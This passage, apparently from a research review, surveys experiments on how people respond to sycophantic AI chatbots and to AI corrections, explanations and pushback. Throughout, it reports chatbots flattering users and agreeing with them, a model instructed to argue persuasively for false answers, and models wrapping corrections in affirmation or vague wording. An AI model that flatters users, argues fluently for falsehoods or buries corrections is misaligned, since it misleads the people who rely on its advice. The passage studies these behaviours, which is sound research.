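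Cheng and colleagues found that giving the affirming reply a friendlier, more human style did not significantly change its effect on participants' judgement of the conflict or their willingness to make amends. Telling participants that the reply came from a person rather than an AI also made no significant difference. The reply had more influence on participants who saw its source as objective. If people assume that machines are impartial, as the machine heuristic suggests, they may trust a machine's agreement more than they should.

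### When people can choose

In these experiments, researchers decided which version of the chatbot each participant used. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) instead let 500 Americans compare versions and choose. Each participant described a personal situation they wanted advice on, then had short conversations with three chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging. The chatbots appeared in random order, without labels describing their styles. Participants then picked the one they would most like to keep talking to.

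People chose the sycophantic chatbot 54.6% of the time, compared with about a third if they had picked randomly among the three chatbots. The result did not depend on the topic or on which chatbot people used first.

People who picked the sycophantic chatbot were more likely than the others to say that it had understood them best, and more likely than those who picked the challenging one to say that it was the easiest to talk to. Those who picked the challenging chatbot were more likely than those who picked the sycophantic one to say that it gave the most objective advice. About the same share of each group said that their choice had given the most useful advice, so the sycophantic chatbot's popularity doesn't seem to come from a belief that its advice was better.

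This experiment also helps with the problem of tone in Naveed and Fain's study, because all three chatbots had the same instructions about tone and style. However, Ibrahim and colleagues used a second step to remove any validating language from the neutral chatbot's replies. That probably removed some warmth along with the agreement, so this experiment doesn't completely separate the two either.

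People might rate a sycophantic chatbot too favorably after a short conversation if they need time to notice its sycophancy. Another study by Ibrahim and colleagues divided 1,364 people among the same three chatbot styles and a group with no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had up to 12 conversations over three weeks about questionable plans or habits, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, where the chatbot's agreement could do harm.

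Participants felt more understood by the sycophantic chatbot than by the neutral or challenging one, found the conversations more helpful, felt better afterwards and were more inclined to act on its advice. They also felt more understood by it as time went on, which we might not expect if its constant agreement had come to seem insincere. The challenging chatbot did not drive people away, though. About 84% of those with a chatbot completed every session, with no significant difference between the styles, although a payment for finishing may have kept some of them going.

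The sycophantic chatbot may have had a downside that its ratings did not reflect. Its users ended up slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than users of the neutral chatbot (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale).

### Whether people simply prefer agreement

Yu and Rau's participants trusted sycophantic replies less than balanced ones, whereas Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that people prefer an assistant that agrees with them. Personal involvement cannot fully explain the difference, since two of Cheng and colleagues' three experiments also asked people to imagine someone else's conflict.

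A better explanation may be that the studies compared different replies. Cheng and colleagues compared an affirming reply with one that found the user at fault. They did not test a reply in between, where Yu and Rau found trust was highest. If trust rises and then falls as validation increases, users could trust either the critical or the affirming reply more, depending on how extreme each is. Testing only those two would miss a reply in between that users would trust more than both.

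Most people in Ibrahim and colleagues' study chose the sycophantic chatbot over a neutral one. But the neutral chatbot's validating language had been removed, so it was probably closer to Yu and Rau's neutral level than to their affirmative level. Participants could not choose a chatbot that acknowledged their feelings and then told them where they might be wrong.

Some evidence suggests that people like a chatbot that acknowledges their view while still raising others. In Sun and Wang's experiment, the version that paid compliments but kept presenting both sides scored 4.03 for authenticity, close to the highest score of 4.09. Thirteen people wrote that they appreciated a chatbot that recognised their view and also gave them others to consider. Naveed and Fain's mildly agreeable version, which could raise concerns after affirming the user, scored about as well as the default, but its ratings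 may partly reflect its tendency to give way when users objected. Some of the apparent preference for agreement may be a preference for acknowledgement. Experiments on polite and direct wording can test this more cleanly.

Results also depend on what researchers ask. People can feel best understood by an assistant that always takes their side and still doubt its competence. Feeling understood may matter more to someone upset about a family argument, while competence presumably matters more to someone checking a contract. This fits Yu and Rau's finding that excessive validation reduced trust most in conflicts about work and tasks.

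People often prefer an agreeable assistant to a cool or critical one, but making it more agreeable does not reliably make it more popular. Naveed and Fain found no detectable benefit from making an assistant more agreeable than their default version, and Yu and Rau found that trust fell when the replies became openly flattering. Sun and Wang's results suggest that agreement loses its appeal when it no longer seems sincere. A moderately sycophantic assistant may never seem insincere, which could explain why Ibrahim and colleagues saw no backlash over three weeks.

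### Correcting an advisor in front of a client

None of these experiments measured trust after an assistant caught a checkable mistake. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* did, but an advisor, not the user, made the mistake. In the experiment, 157 participants played students planning their courses with a simulated academic advisor. In some conversations, the advisor failed to notice that one of the chosen courses was invalid. Depending on the group, the advisor worked alone, asked an AI to check the plan, or worked with an AI that monitored the conversation and flagged errors automatically. Every participant ended up with a valid schedule.

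After the advisor made a mistake, participants rated the advisor less trustworthy on several measures and were less willing to use the same advisor again, even though the student came to no harm. The researchers expected the AI to gain some of the credit when it was involved, but trust in it did not rise.

Trust in the advisor fell most when no AI was present and least when the AI monitored the conversation automatically, but the differences were not statistically significant. With about 26 participants in each of its six groups, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. If the pattern is real, it would suggest that a visible safety check reduces the loss of trust.

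The AI's failure to gain trust is somewhat surprising because, in the earlier yes/no example, a user who checks a disagreement and finds that the assistant was right should think better of it. Perhaps these participants knew too little about the course rules to appreciate the catch, or perhaps they expected an AI checker to find such errors. They also had no stake in the advisor's reputation. A user whose own mistake the assistant points out might feel embarrassed and trust it less, but might also be better able to check the correction and see that it was right.

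## Experiments on whether people change their answer

People can dislike an assistant that disagrees with them and still take its advice. Other experiments therefore measure adoption directly.

### Right and wrong corrections

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* comes close to testing how people respond when an AI correctly objects to a verifiable mistake. In its first experiment, 123 psychology students answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and said how confident they were. Each student then discussed five of the questions with a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4.5. After each conversation, they answered the question again and saw the correct answer.

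The researchers told the chatbot which answer to argue for and allowed it to make false claims. In the first four conversations, a "helpful" chatbot always argued for the correct answer, an "unhelpful" one always argued for the wrong answer, and a "mixed" one argued for each half the time. These conversations covered two questions the student had got right and two they had got wrong, all with high confidence. So the helpful chatbot disagreed only when the student was confidently wrong, and the unhelpful one only when the student was confidently right.

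When the helpful chatbot correctly disagreed with students, 80% adopted its answer in the first conversation and 95% in the fourth. When the unhelpful chatbot wrongly disagreed, 56% adopted its answer in the first conversation and 35% in the fourth, after some experience of its errors. These figures come from an exploratory analysis, and each is based on only about 20 students, because each student encountered two disagreements in the first four conversations.

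In the fifth conversation, the chatbot always disagreed with the student, on a question the student had felt very unsure about. The helpful chatbot persuaded 95% of students, and the unhelpful one persuaded 61%. Students' confidence in their first answers to these questions averaged only 21%, and the researchers estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance. The 61% therefore does not mean that students had forgotten what they had learned by the fourth conversation.

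The helpful chatbot was just as persuasive when it was wrong. In the fifth conversation, the chatbot argued for a false answer with half the students, and 96% of those in the helpful group adopted it. Across all three groups, students were right 51% of the time before the last conversation and 47% afterwards.

Students could tell right corrections from wrong ones only when they felt sure of their first answer. Across the opening conversations of this experiment and a second one, which all concerned confident answers, the chatbot changed 84% of answers when it argued for the truth and 57% when it argued for a falsehood. On the questions at the end, where students were unsure, it was no more persuasive when it argued for the truth (76%) than for a falsehood (82%). Users who know little about a subject may therefore accept corrections readily but struggle to spot the bad ones.

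### What a track record teaches

The students in the first experiment could learn from the chatbot's mistakes because they saw the correct answer each time. The 128 students in the second experiment were not shown the correct answers. In the last conversation, the helpful chatbot persuaded 90% of students, the mixed one 88% and the unhelpful one 89%, so the chatbot's record made no difference.

The third experiment randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not. This time, the last question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the chatbot always supported the wrong answer. Some students had a conversation with the chatbot, while others saw only a single line stating its answer without reasons. The table shows how many gave up their correct answer.

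| Gave up a correct answer | Chatbot had always been right | Chatbot had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| One-line message, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| One-line message, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

Feedback helped students resist a chatbot that had always been wrong, but when the chatbot had always been right, feedback made them more likely to accept its first error. Two-thirds of the students in that position gave up a correct answer they had been almost certain of. As the earlier yes/no example showed, it is reasonable to trust an assistant that has been right four times, but the more users trust a good assistant, the less likely they are to catch its occasional mistakes.

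Students relied heavily on the chatbot from the first conversation, and their reliance fell mainly when they saw it make mistakes. The researchers had expected students to distrust it at first and come to trust it as it proved accurate. Outside the laboratory, people may seldom see such mistakes, because they often ask about things they do not know, the results of career or financial advice may take years to appear, and some questions never get a clear answer.

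Conversations persuaded far more students than one-line messages did (42% against 17% in the last round). This fits Yaniv's explanation that people discount advice when they cannot see the reasons behind it. The reasons also seem to have helped students judge the advice, since conversations increased the adoption of right corrections much more than wrong ones. In the earlier rounds without feedback, conversations changed 81% of answers when the chatbot was right and 48% when it was wrong, compared with 25% and 32% for one-line messages.

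These rates may be higher than an ordinary assistant would achieve, because the chatbot was instructed to be as persuasive as possible. The researchers say that comparable studies tend to shift people's agreement by around 10 percentage points. In the last round of the first experiment, confidence in the chatbot's answer rose by 33 points. They suggest that this larger shift may be partly due to the students' uncertainty, or that reasoning questions may suit a chatbot's detailed style better than political and social topics do. Uncertainty cannot be the whole explanation, because conversations in the third experiment moved even very confident students by 39 points.

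Conversations with a language model can also weaken beliefs that matter more to people than their answer to a physics puzzle. In a 2024 study by Costello and colleagues, such conversations reduced belief in conspiracy theories.

### AI and human advisors

People might follow a chatbot because of what it says or because they assume an AI is likely to be right. A fourth experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* offers some evidence about this. In it, 263 Americans each had an advisor that was either GPT-5, a later OpenAI model, or another participant. The instructions called both simply "an advisor", and participants saw the correct answer after each conversation.

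When the advisor disagreed in the first conversation, GPT-5 persuaded 83% of participants and human advisors persuaded 50%. A good record made only the AI more persuasive. In the last conversation, GPT-5 persuaded 90% of participants if it had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time. Human advisors persuaded 51% and 45%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Believing that the advisor was an AI does not seem to explain this advantage. About half the participants with a human advisor wrongly thought they were talking to an AI, and they adopted the advisor's answer about as often as those who recognised a human (51% against 47%). This comparison is only suggestive, because the experiment did not assign the label "AI" at random. GPT-5's messages were about four times as long as the human advisors', so it may have persuaded more people by giving them more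 information and argument.

Human advisors were also less persuasive when they argued for a wrong answer, persuading 33% of participants in the last conversation, compared with 65% when they argued for the correct one. Their lowest rate was 26%, when they were assigned a wrong answer that they had rejected earlier. GPT-5 persuaded 78% with correct answers and 63% with wrong ones. This gap was smaller than the human one, but not reliably so. It is consistent with the worry that a fluent assistant may give users fewer clues that its correction is mistaken.

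### Perceived expertise

In all four experiments, participants were harder to persuade when they were more confident in their first answer. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* looked at perceived expertise, a broader kind of confidence. In this study, 455 people faced eight decisions about personal finance, such as choosing a credit card or planning for retirement. Each decision had four or five options, two of which were sound. Participants made a choice, read the AI's advice and then kept or changed their choice, but never found out whether they had been right.

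Some participants received advice on every decision. The researchers told the others that the AI would advise only when its input seemed useful. On two of the middle four decisions, chosen at random, these participants saw only "No advice available". On the last two decisions, the AI gave every participant a sound recommendation that differed from their own choice.

The researchers classed participants as having high perceived expertise if their ratings of their own financial skills were in the top 30%. The table shows how often people accepted the last two recommendations.

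| Recommendations accepted | Advice on every decision | Advice on some decisions |
|---|---|---|
| High perceived expertise | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Lower perceived expertise | 73.4% | 68.1% |

When they received constant advice, self-rated experts accepted about half as many recommendations as the other participants. Research on egocentric discounting predicts a difference in this direction. Occasionally withholding advice raised the experts' acceptance by 15 percentage points. Acceptance among the other participants fell by about five points, but not significantly in statistical terms.

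Participants' beliefs about their skill mattered more here than their measured skill. The effect of selective advice differed between self-rated experts and other participants, but not between accurate and inaccurate participants. An assistant that tailored its advice to users' actual ability could therefore misjudge how an overconfident beginner would react.

Greater acceptance did not always improve answers, because participants who had already picked a sound option gained nothing by switching to the other sound one. But among self-rated experts, acceptance increased more when their first choice had been poor, and selective advice improved their final accuracy more than other participants'. Both findings come from exploratory analyses, and the increase after poor first choices narrowly missed statistical significance.

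### Mental effort or reactance

Selective advice seems to have prevented a decline in acceptance rather than made people more willing to accept advice. When self-rated experts had first made a poor choice, those given constant advice accepted 56.7% of recommendations early in the session and 41.4% later. Those given selective advice accepted 60.6% before the AI first withheld advice and 67.2% afterwards.

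One possible reason is mental effort. People who think they know the subject may have to weigh every recommendation against a firm view of their own, and an AI that sometimes gives no advice leaves them fewer to weigh. Self-rated experts reported less effort with selective advice than with constant advice (2.14 against 2.64 on a five-point scale), while other participants reported 2.81 in both groups. People who reported less effort also accepted more advice.

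However, effort probably explains only part of the difference. In the researchers' main statistical model, reduced effort raised self-rated experts' acceptance by about 2.3 percentage points, compared with an overall difference of 15 points. Participants also reported their effort after making all the decisions, so those who had rejected the advice may simply have remembered the task as more tiring.

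Reactance could also explain the decline. Participants who received constant advice faced about three disagreements in the first six decisions, compared with one for those who received selective advice, and the experts in the constant-advice group may have become annoyed. If so, acceptance should have fallen most among those who had faced the most disagreement.

Among the 55 self-rated experts with constant advice, acceptance fell from 56.7% to 38.2% for those who had up to three disagreements and to 45.8% for those who had more. The number of disagreements did not significantly predict acceptance in this group. Among less confident participants, more disagreement was associated with more acceptance.

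These results are evidence against the idea that each disagreement adds to a user's irritation, but they do not rule out reactance. The AI corrected poor choices, so people who made more mistakes tended to face more disagreement, and they may also have had more reason to listen. The AI also explained the financial principles behind its recommendations, and a bossier AI might have produced a different pattern.

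The researchers also tested whether silence made the remaining advice seem more valuable. The results did not support this explanation, because self-rated experts who received selective advice did not report a significantly larger increase in confidence in the AI's recommendations than other participants did.

### Experts and novices in medicine

Resisting advice can be a mistake or a sign of good judgement, and medical studies contain examples of both. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of health professionals using AI advice. These studies usually defined experts by their training or years of experience, which may not match people's own view of their skill.

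Four of the five studies that compared attitudes found that experts trusted the AI less or thought it less helpful than non-experts did. Five studies found that experts followed the AI less, while five others found no clear relationship between expertise and following the AI.

Lower trust did not necessarily harm experts' decisions. Two studies found that experts were less likely than non-experts to follow incorrect advice, and one found that clinicians with more confidence in themselves were also less likely to follow it. Nine studies found that AI improved the performance of experts and non-experts about equally, six found a larger benefit for non-experts, and two found a larger benefit for experts. Non-experts may gain more partly because they have more mistakes to correct.

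Good advice does not always improve decisions. Jackson and colleagues cite an experiment by Goh and colleagues in which giving physicians a chatbot did not improve their diagnostic reasoning, although the chatbot alone did better than the physicians. It is unclear from the average result whether the physicians rejected correct suggestions, accepted wrong ones or did not ask the chatbot the right questions.

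In two studies, clinicians with negative views of AI accepted advice more often when told it came from a person. The source label may therefore affect whether people who already distrust AI accept advice, even though beliefs about the source made little difference in the experiment with GPT-5.

The review counts findings and does not estimate an average effect, so a small difference counts as much as a large one. Only five of the 45 studies measured attitudes, decisions and performance together, and only two took place in real clinical settings. This makes it hard to tell when experts' scepticism protects patients and when it deprives them of a useful correction.

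### Liking advice and following it

People can value advice highly without acting on it. In the donation experiment by Maier and colleagues, participants rated the chatbot higher than human advisors for trustworthiness (5.64 against 4.35 on a seven-point scale) and rationality (5.82 against 4.45), and found its advice more convincing. But there were no statistically significant differences between groups in how much of a £97 lottery prize they gave to charity. People advised by the chatbot gave an average of £25.80, those advised by another person gave £28.30, and those without an advisor gave £30.40.

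The chatbot almost never challenged anyone, so this result does not mean that people ignored a trusted advisor that disagreed with them. When the chatbot suggested a donation, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the £35.90 that human advisors suggested. But when the researchers asked the model to make the decision itself, outside any conversation with a participant, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. Maier and colleagues conclude that it adapted its recommendations to the person it was talking to.

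An advisor that recommends roughly what people already have in mind may earn good ratings but have little effect on what they do. The experiment shows that high ratings need not lead to different behaviour, but it provides little evidence of how participants would have responded to real pushback. The groups' averages could also be similar even if individuals moved in opposite directions, and the statistical evidence that the groups were alike was only weak to moderate.

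### Agreeable chatbots and first leanings

An agreeable chatbot might push people further towards whatever they already wanted to do. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested this with about 1,500 Americans, who each made ten decisions from a set of 30. Some decisions had a correct answer, such as estimating a tax bill, while others depended on personal preference, such as how much of $3 to share with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then talked to an ordinary chatbot, talked to a more sycophantic one or went straight to their final decision.

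Even the ordinary chatbot was fairly sycophantic. On average, 62% of the arguments it raised supported the participant's leaning, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic version. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 54 other models and found that their ordinary chatbot was about as sycophantic as those models were on average.

To measure the effect of the conversations, the researchers compared the final choices of people who had initially leaned in opposite directions. Suppose that people leaning towards sharing send $1.80 on average and people leaning against it send $0.60, a gap of $1.20. A chatbot that encourages everyone's first impulse should widen the gap, and one that makes people reconsider should narrow it.

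A few minutes of conversation with the ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap by 0.22 standard deviations, roughly a fifth of the gap of about 1.03 standard deviations without a chatbot. The more sycophantic chatbot did not significantly move people towards or away from their first leaning.

This surprised many researchers. Of 249 experts who predicted the results, 82% expected a sycophantic chatbot to widen the gap. The ordinary chatbot seemed to widen it in only one of the 30 tasks, which asked participants what they would pay for coffee, and the evidence for that effect was borderline.

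Moving away from a first leaning helps only if the leaning was mistaken. On tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot reduced errors by an average of 0.12 standard deviations. The more sycophantic version appeared to reduce errors less, although this difference was not always statistically significant. It also made participants more certain of their choices.

Reactance cannot easily explain why people moved away from their first leaning. If the chatbot's flattery had irritated them, the more sycophantic version should have driven them further away, but it had the opposite effect. Conlon and Schwardmann think the ordinary chatbot still raised enough arguments people had neglected to change their minds. In their data, the balance of arguments for and against the leaning predicted the chatbot's effect better than flattery or agreement did.

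A friendly reply can therefore be mild pushback if it includes a good reason to reconsider. Participants in this study did not seem to want more agreement than that, since they rated the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. This fits Naveed and Fain's earlier finding that making an already agreeable assistant more agreeable did not improve its ratings.

### When the assistant chooses the evidence

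Agreement can do more harm when the assistant decides what evidence the user sees. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show mathematically that this can make even a perfectly rational person with no wish to be proved right overconfident. The person only has to assume that the examples are a fair sample when the assistant chose them to fit the person's guess.

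Suppose a user sees the numbers 2, 4, 6 and considers two rules equally likely, "even numbers that go up by two" and "any even numbers". The second rule is correct, and only 20% of sequences drawn from it go up by two. The user guesses the first rule, and a sycophantic assistant offers 8, 10, 12 as another example.

If the user assumes this example was chosen at random, their belief in the wrong rule should rise from 50% to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2), or about 83%. A second such example should raise it to about 96%. The user has reasoned correctly from each example but learned nothing about the true rule. If the assistant had drawn its examples at random from those that fit the true rule, the first would have had an 80% chance of refuting the wrong one.

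In this model, individual users become more certain, but their average belief in the wrong rule stays at 50%. Half the users would guess the wrong rule, and their belief in it would rise to 83% after one example. The other half would guess the right rule and see examples of that instead, so their average belief in the wrong rule would fall to 17%.

Batista and Griffiths tested this idea with 557 people, who tried to discover a rule from the starting sequence 2, 4, 6. The rule was that all three numbers had to be even. Over three rounds, participants stated a guess, rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100 and received another sequence from a chatbot.

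One version of the chatbot gave sequences that fitted the participant's guess, and another gave sequences that contradicted it, such as 2, 8, 14 for someone who guessed "increases by 2". A third version took sequences from a random list of even numbers, and a default version of GPT-5.1 had no instructions about which sequences to give. The table shows how many people found the rule and how their confidence changed between the first and third rounds.

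| Sequences shown | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| Contradicted the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| Fitted the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| Chosen by default GPT-5.1 | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

Random examples were clearly the most useful. People who saw them found the rule five times as often as people who used the default chatbot. People who saw contradicting examples found the rule more often than people who saw fitting examples, but the difference was not statistically significant. Their advantage over people who used the default chatbot was significant only on a one-sided test, which checks for a difference only in the predicted direction.

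Contradicting examples had a much clearer effect on confidence. Among people who never found the rule, confidence fell by 15.8 points if they saw contradicting examples and rose by 10.5 points if they saw fitting ones. The fall was appropriate because their guesses were wrong. Like pushback without a correction, contradicting examples often made people doubt a mistaken guess, but few people went on to find the right answer. The experiment did not test an assistant that told people the rule.

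Of the people who saw random examples, 16% left before giving a final confidence rating, compared with about 2% of those who saw fitting examples. If discouraged participants were more likely to leave, the random-example figures for those who stayed could be misleading.

Differences between the two experiments may explain why the default chatbot did poorly here, while Conlon and Schwardmann found that an ordinary chatbot improved decisions. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants had a full description of each problem, and more than a third of the chatbot's arguments opposed the participant's first leaning. The people looking for the number rule depended on the chatbot for every new example. Batista and Griffiths also had no group that worked without a chatbot, so although the default version was worse than random examples, we can't tell from their experiment whether it was worse than no help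 at all.

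## Experiments on phrasing, explanation and stated confidence

In most of the experiments so far, researchers varied whether the chatbot agreed with people. They can also vary how it objects, by making its wording gentler, having it give reasons, or changing how sure it sounds. Each of these changes can affect how people feel about the objection, how often they accept it, and how well they tell right objections from wrong ones.

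### Direct, polite and hesitant wording

In *Polite But Boring?*, Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026) compared three ways for a chatbot to object to a plan. They asked 158 Americans to imagine that they had resolved to improve a habit but now intended to do the opposite. In one scenario, someone with high blood pressure had decided to eat less salt and fat but was about to order fast food. Other scenarios concerned sleep, spending, travel, saving water and voting. Participants clicked a button that sent a prepared opening message, then typed the intention the scenario had assigned them. The chatbot then objected in one or two sentences.

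The direct chatbot gave orders, such as "You should not use a hosepipe." The polite one made suggestions, such as "have you considered trying a lighter meal". The hesitant one seemed to reveal disapproval by accident and then correct itself: "Oh, watering with the hose, hmm I mean, you might want to consider".

| | Direct | Polite | Hesitant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger (1 to 7) | 2.45 | 1.73 | 2.39 |
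| Threat to freedom (1 to 7) | 2.75 | 2.00 | 2.83 |
| Surprise (1 to 7) | 2.26 | 1.87 | 2.52 |
| Persuasiveness (1 to 7) | 2.62 | 3.44 | 3.00 |
| Said they would change their plan | 10.8% | 32.7% | 22.1% |
| Said the objection had no effect on their plan | 52.0% | 27.3% | 40.4% |

Polite wording improved people's feelings and intentions. Anger was low on average even with the direct chatbot, but some people reacted strongly. One wanted to watch television despite the chatbot's objection, "just to spite the algorithm, even though I knew it was correct". A study that measured only beliefs would miss this reaction.

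Many people found the polite chatbot dull. One wrote, "The response was mild and I would probably just forget about it". However, the three styles did not differ significantly in how much people said the message caught their attention or made them think. Each participant received only two objections, so the experiment can't show whether people start to ignore a polite assistant that objects every day.

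The hesitant chatbot provoked about as much anger as the direct one. Some people enjoyed it and compared it to a sarcastic friend, while others found it rude. One person said its odd wording made it seem unreliable. Hesitation therefore doesn't work well in place of politeness, at least when it hints at disapproval.

The direct and polite messages differed in several ways. The direct ones told people what they "should" do, a word that earlier research had linked to reactance, and gave no reasons. Some polite ones mentioned a benefit, such as a smaller carbon footprint, and several were questions. The experiment therefore can't show whether turning an objection into a question helps by itself. The results also apply more to commands than to direct statements that don't tell anyone what to do, such as "The total is 412."

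Being direct may also be compatible with respecting people's freedom. Cox and colleagues cite an experiment by Carpenter and Pascual in which some direct requests were followed by a reminder that people were free to refuse. People found these requests less threatening than polite requests or direct requests without the reminder, and were more likely to comply with them.

### When gentle wording hides the correction

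*Pushback in a Haystack* examines how language models word gentle objections to factual errors and whether readers take them in. Such objections can be much harder to notice than a suggestion like "have you considered a lighter meal", where the user knows what the chatbot is objecting to.

*Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested seven models in five languages with requests containing false statements from a set of exam questions. In some requests, a student wanted study resources about the statement or a professor wanted academic papers, and neither asked whether it was true. About 65% of the replies to these requests contained some pushback, but typically fewer than half of those said outright that the statement was wrong. Others used phrases such as "is increasingly viewed as an oversimplification".

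In 29% of all replies to these requests, the model mixed pushback with praise or confirmation, usually affirming the statement first. The replies averaged about 47 lines, of which only two or three contained any pushback.

The researchers then tested 300 people who spoke English, German or Chinese. Each person rated the accuracy of five false statements from 1 to 5, read a model's reply to each statement and then rated the statement again. To disguise the purpose, the researchers asked people to pick useful search terms from the replies. Depending on the group, the replies refuted the statement explicitly, pushed back indirectly, affirmed it before pushing back indirectly, or only affirmed it.

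Among English and German speakers, only explicit refutation reliably moved beliefs in the right direction. After an explicit refutation, 47% of ratings by English speakers and 44% by German speakers classed the false statement as inaccurate, compared with 29% in both languages after indirect pushback. Explicit refutation still left more than half of the ratings uncorrected, perhaps because some readers overlooked it in a long, technical reply.

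Among the Chinese speakers, by contrast, only affirmation followed by indirect pushback significantly changed beliefs. They may be more used to recognizing implied criticism, but that would not explain why indirect pushback without affirmation had no significant effect. They also reported more education than the other two groups. Chance could easily have contributed to the difference, since the 300 participants were spread over 12 combinations of language and reply, or about 25 in each if the groups were equal.

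Readers in this study had not made the false claims themselves, so their pride was not at stake, and the researchers did not measure anger or trust. Cox and colleagues did measure anger, but they studied plans rather than false beliefs. So neither experiment can show how much annoyance a clearer factual correction would cause, or whether that annoyance would cancel out the benefit.

The two sets of results are compatible, however. The polite chatbot's whole message was its objection, while the indirect pushback was a small part of a long reply. Gentleness may do little harm if the correction is easy to find and understand. An assistant could be both clear and gentle by opening with a statement that a claim is false, then leaving the user to decide what to do.

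Developers may be able to make models correct users more explicitly. When the researchers made replies begin with "Wait a minute", an intervention from earlier work, the models pushed back against false statements more often and with less affirmation, but they also sometimes objected to true statements.

### How explanations change reliance

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested how users respond when an assistant adds an explanation or links to sources. They registered their hypotheses and planned analysis in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results later. The 308 American participants each answered eight difficult questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. For each question, they saw a reply from a fictional assistant called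 Theta, whose answers were wrong half the time.

Participants did not answer on their own first, so the study measured whether they agreed with Theta, not whether they adopted a correction. It is relevant because a user who receives a correction also has to decide whether to believe the assistant. The first two rows of the table show the study's results, and the other two are calculated from them. The last row assumes that people would agree at the same rates with a more accurate assistant.

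| | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with right answers | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Agreed with wrong answers | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Participants' accuracy if Theta is right 50% of the time | 44.5% | 47.7% | 52.6% | 51.5% |
| Participants' accuracy if Theta is right 90% of the time | 62.7% | 72.1% | 69.2% | 74.2% |

Without any support, people agreed with wrong answers more often than right ones. This is probably because Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly, so the wrong answers seemed more plausible.

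Explanations made users more likely to agree with Theta whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them more likely to agree when it was right and less likely when it was wrong. Sources alone would therefore give the best results for an assistant that is wrong half the time. If the assistant were right 90% of the time, there would be fewer errors to catch, and the extra agreement from explanations would be more useful.

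Of the 308 participants, 189 did not open any of the sources. When Theta was wrong, participants were right 37% of the time if they had opened a source and 24% if they had not. People who chose to open one may have been more careful anyway, but 45 participants wrote that they had overruled Theta when it conflicted with its sources. These sources were all real and mostly accurate. Invented or irrelevant links might make a wrong answer look better without helping anyone check it.

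### Why a wrong correction can gain from an explanation

Kim and colleagues created explanations for wrong answers by asking ChatGPT why each one was correct. It usually produced a plausible paragraph. When the reply included no sources, participants rated its justification 5.52 out of 7 if the answer was right and 5.51 if it was wrong.

A language model's explanation of its answer is an argument for that answer, not necessarily a description of how the model reached it, and the model can write a fluent argument for either side. Readers who know the subject can check the argument, but others may have to judge it by its fluency and detail, and a wrong explanation can be as fluent and detailed as a right one.

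An explanation can also keep people from asking follow-up questions that might reveal a mistake. When Theta gave a wrong answer without sources, 65% of participants wanted to ask a follow-up question if the answer had no explanation, but only 28% did if it had one.

Yaniv's account of advice also suggests that giving reasons should make people discount advice less, even bad advice, unless they can tell that the reasons are bad.

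Participants were less likely to accept a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers happened to do so. One claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is roughly half. Participants still agreed with 70% of the wrong answers that had contradictory explanations, compared with 83% of those with consistent ones. The difference could partly reflect the particular questions.

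Whether an explanation helps may therefore depend on whether the user can check it. Explanations seemed to help the psychology students in the earlier experiment, but many of their questions involved logic or probability, where a student can follow the argument and notice a bad step. Kim and colleagues asked about obscure facts, which nobody can work out by reasoning.

### Explanations that depend on the user's trust

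An assistant could also give reasons to doubt its own answer. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, tested when this helps. Laypeople each answered 30 science questions, and doctors each diagnosed 30 invented patients. They answered each problem before and after seeing a simulated AI's answer and percentage confidence, then learned who had been right and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

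When the AI disagreed with a doctor's first answer, doctors accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses if their trust was high and 8% if it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses if their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

Srinivasan and Thomason then tried two kinds of explanation. When a participant's trust was below 5, the AI gave reasons for its answer. This reduced rejection of right answers by 13% to 31%, depending on the task. When trust was above 8, the AI kept its answer but added a counter-explanation, giving one or two reasons why the answer might be wrong. This reduced acceptance of wrong answers by 10% to 23%. Participants' final accuracy improved in both cases.

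The same explanations helped less when the AI gave them every time. Constant supporting explanations even made the doctors less accurate. The researchers suspect that participants who always got explanations saw many misleading ones and stopped trusting them. Constant counter-explanations may have become easy to ignore.

Some of the benefit may come from slowing people down. A ten-second pause before the final decision, with no explanation, also reduced over-reliance when trust was high. The supporting explanations came with a 15-second wait, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of reading reasons from the effect of having time to think.

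This method would also be hard to use in an ordinary assistant, which has no measure of how much the user trusts it. The researchers tried to estimate trust from participants' behaviour, but their estimates were not accurate enough. Each condition had only 20 or 30 people, so the percentages are uncertain.

### Whether reasons make people less annoyed

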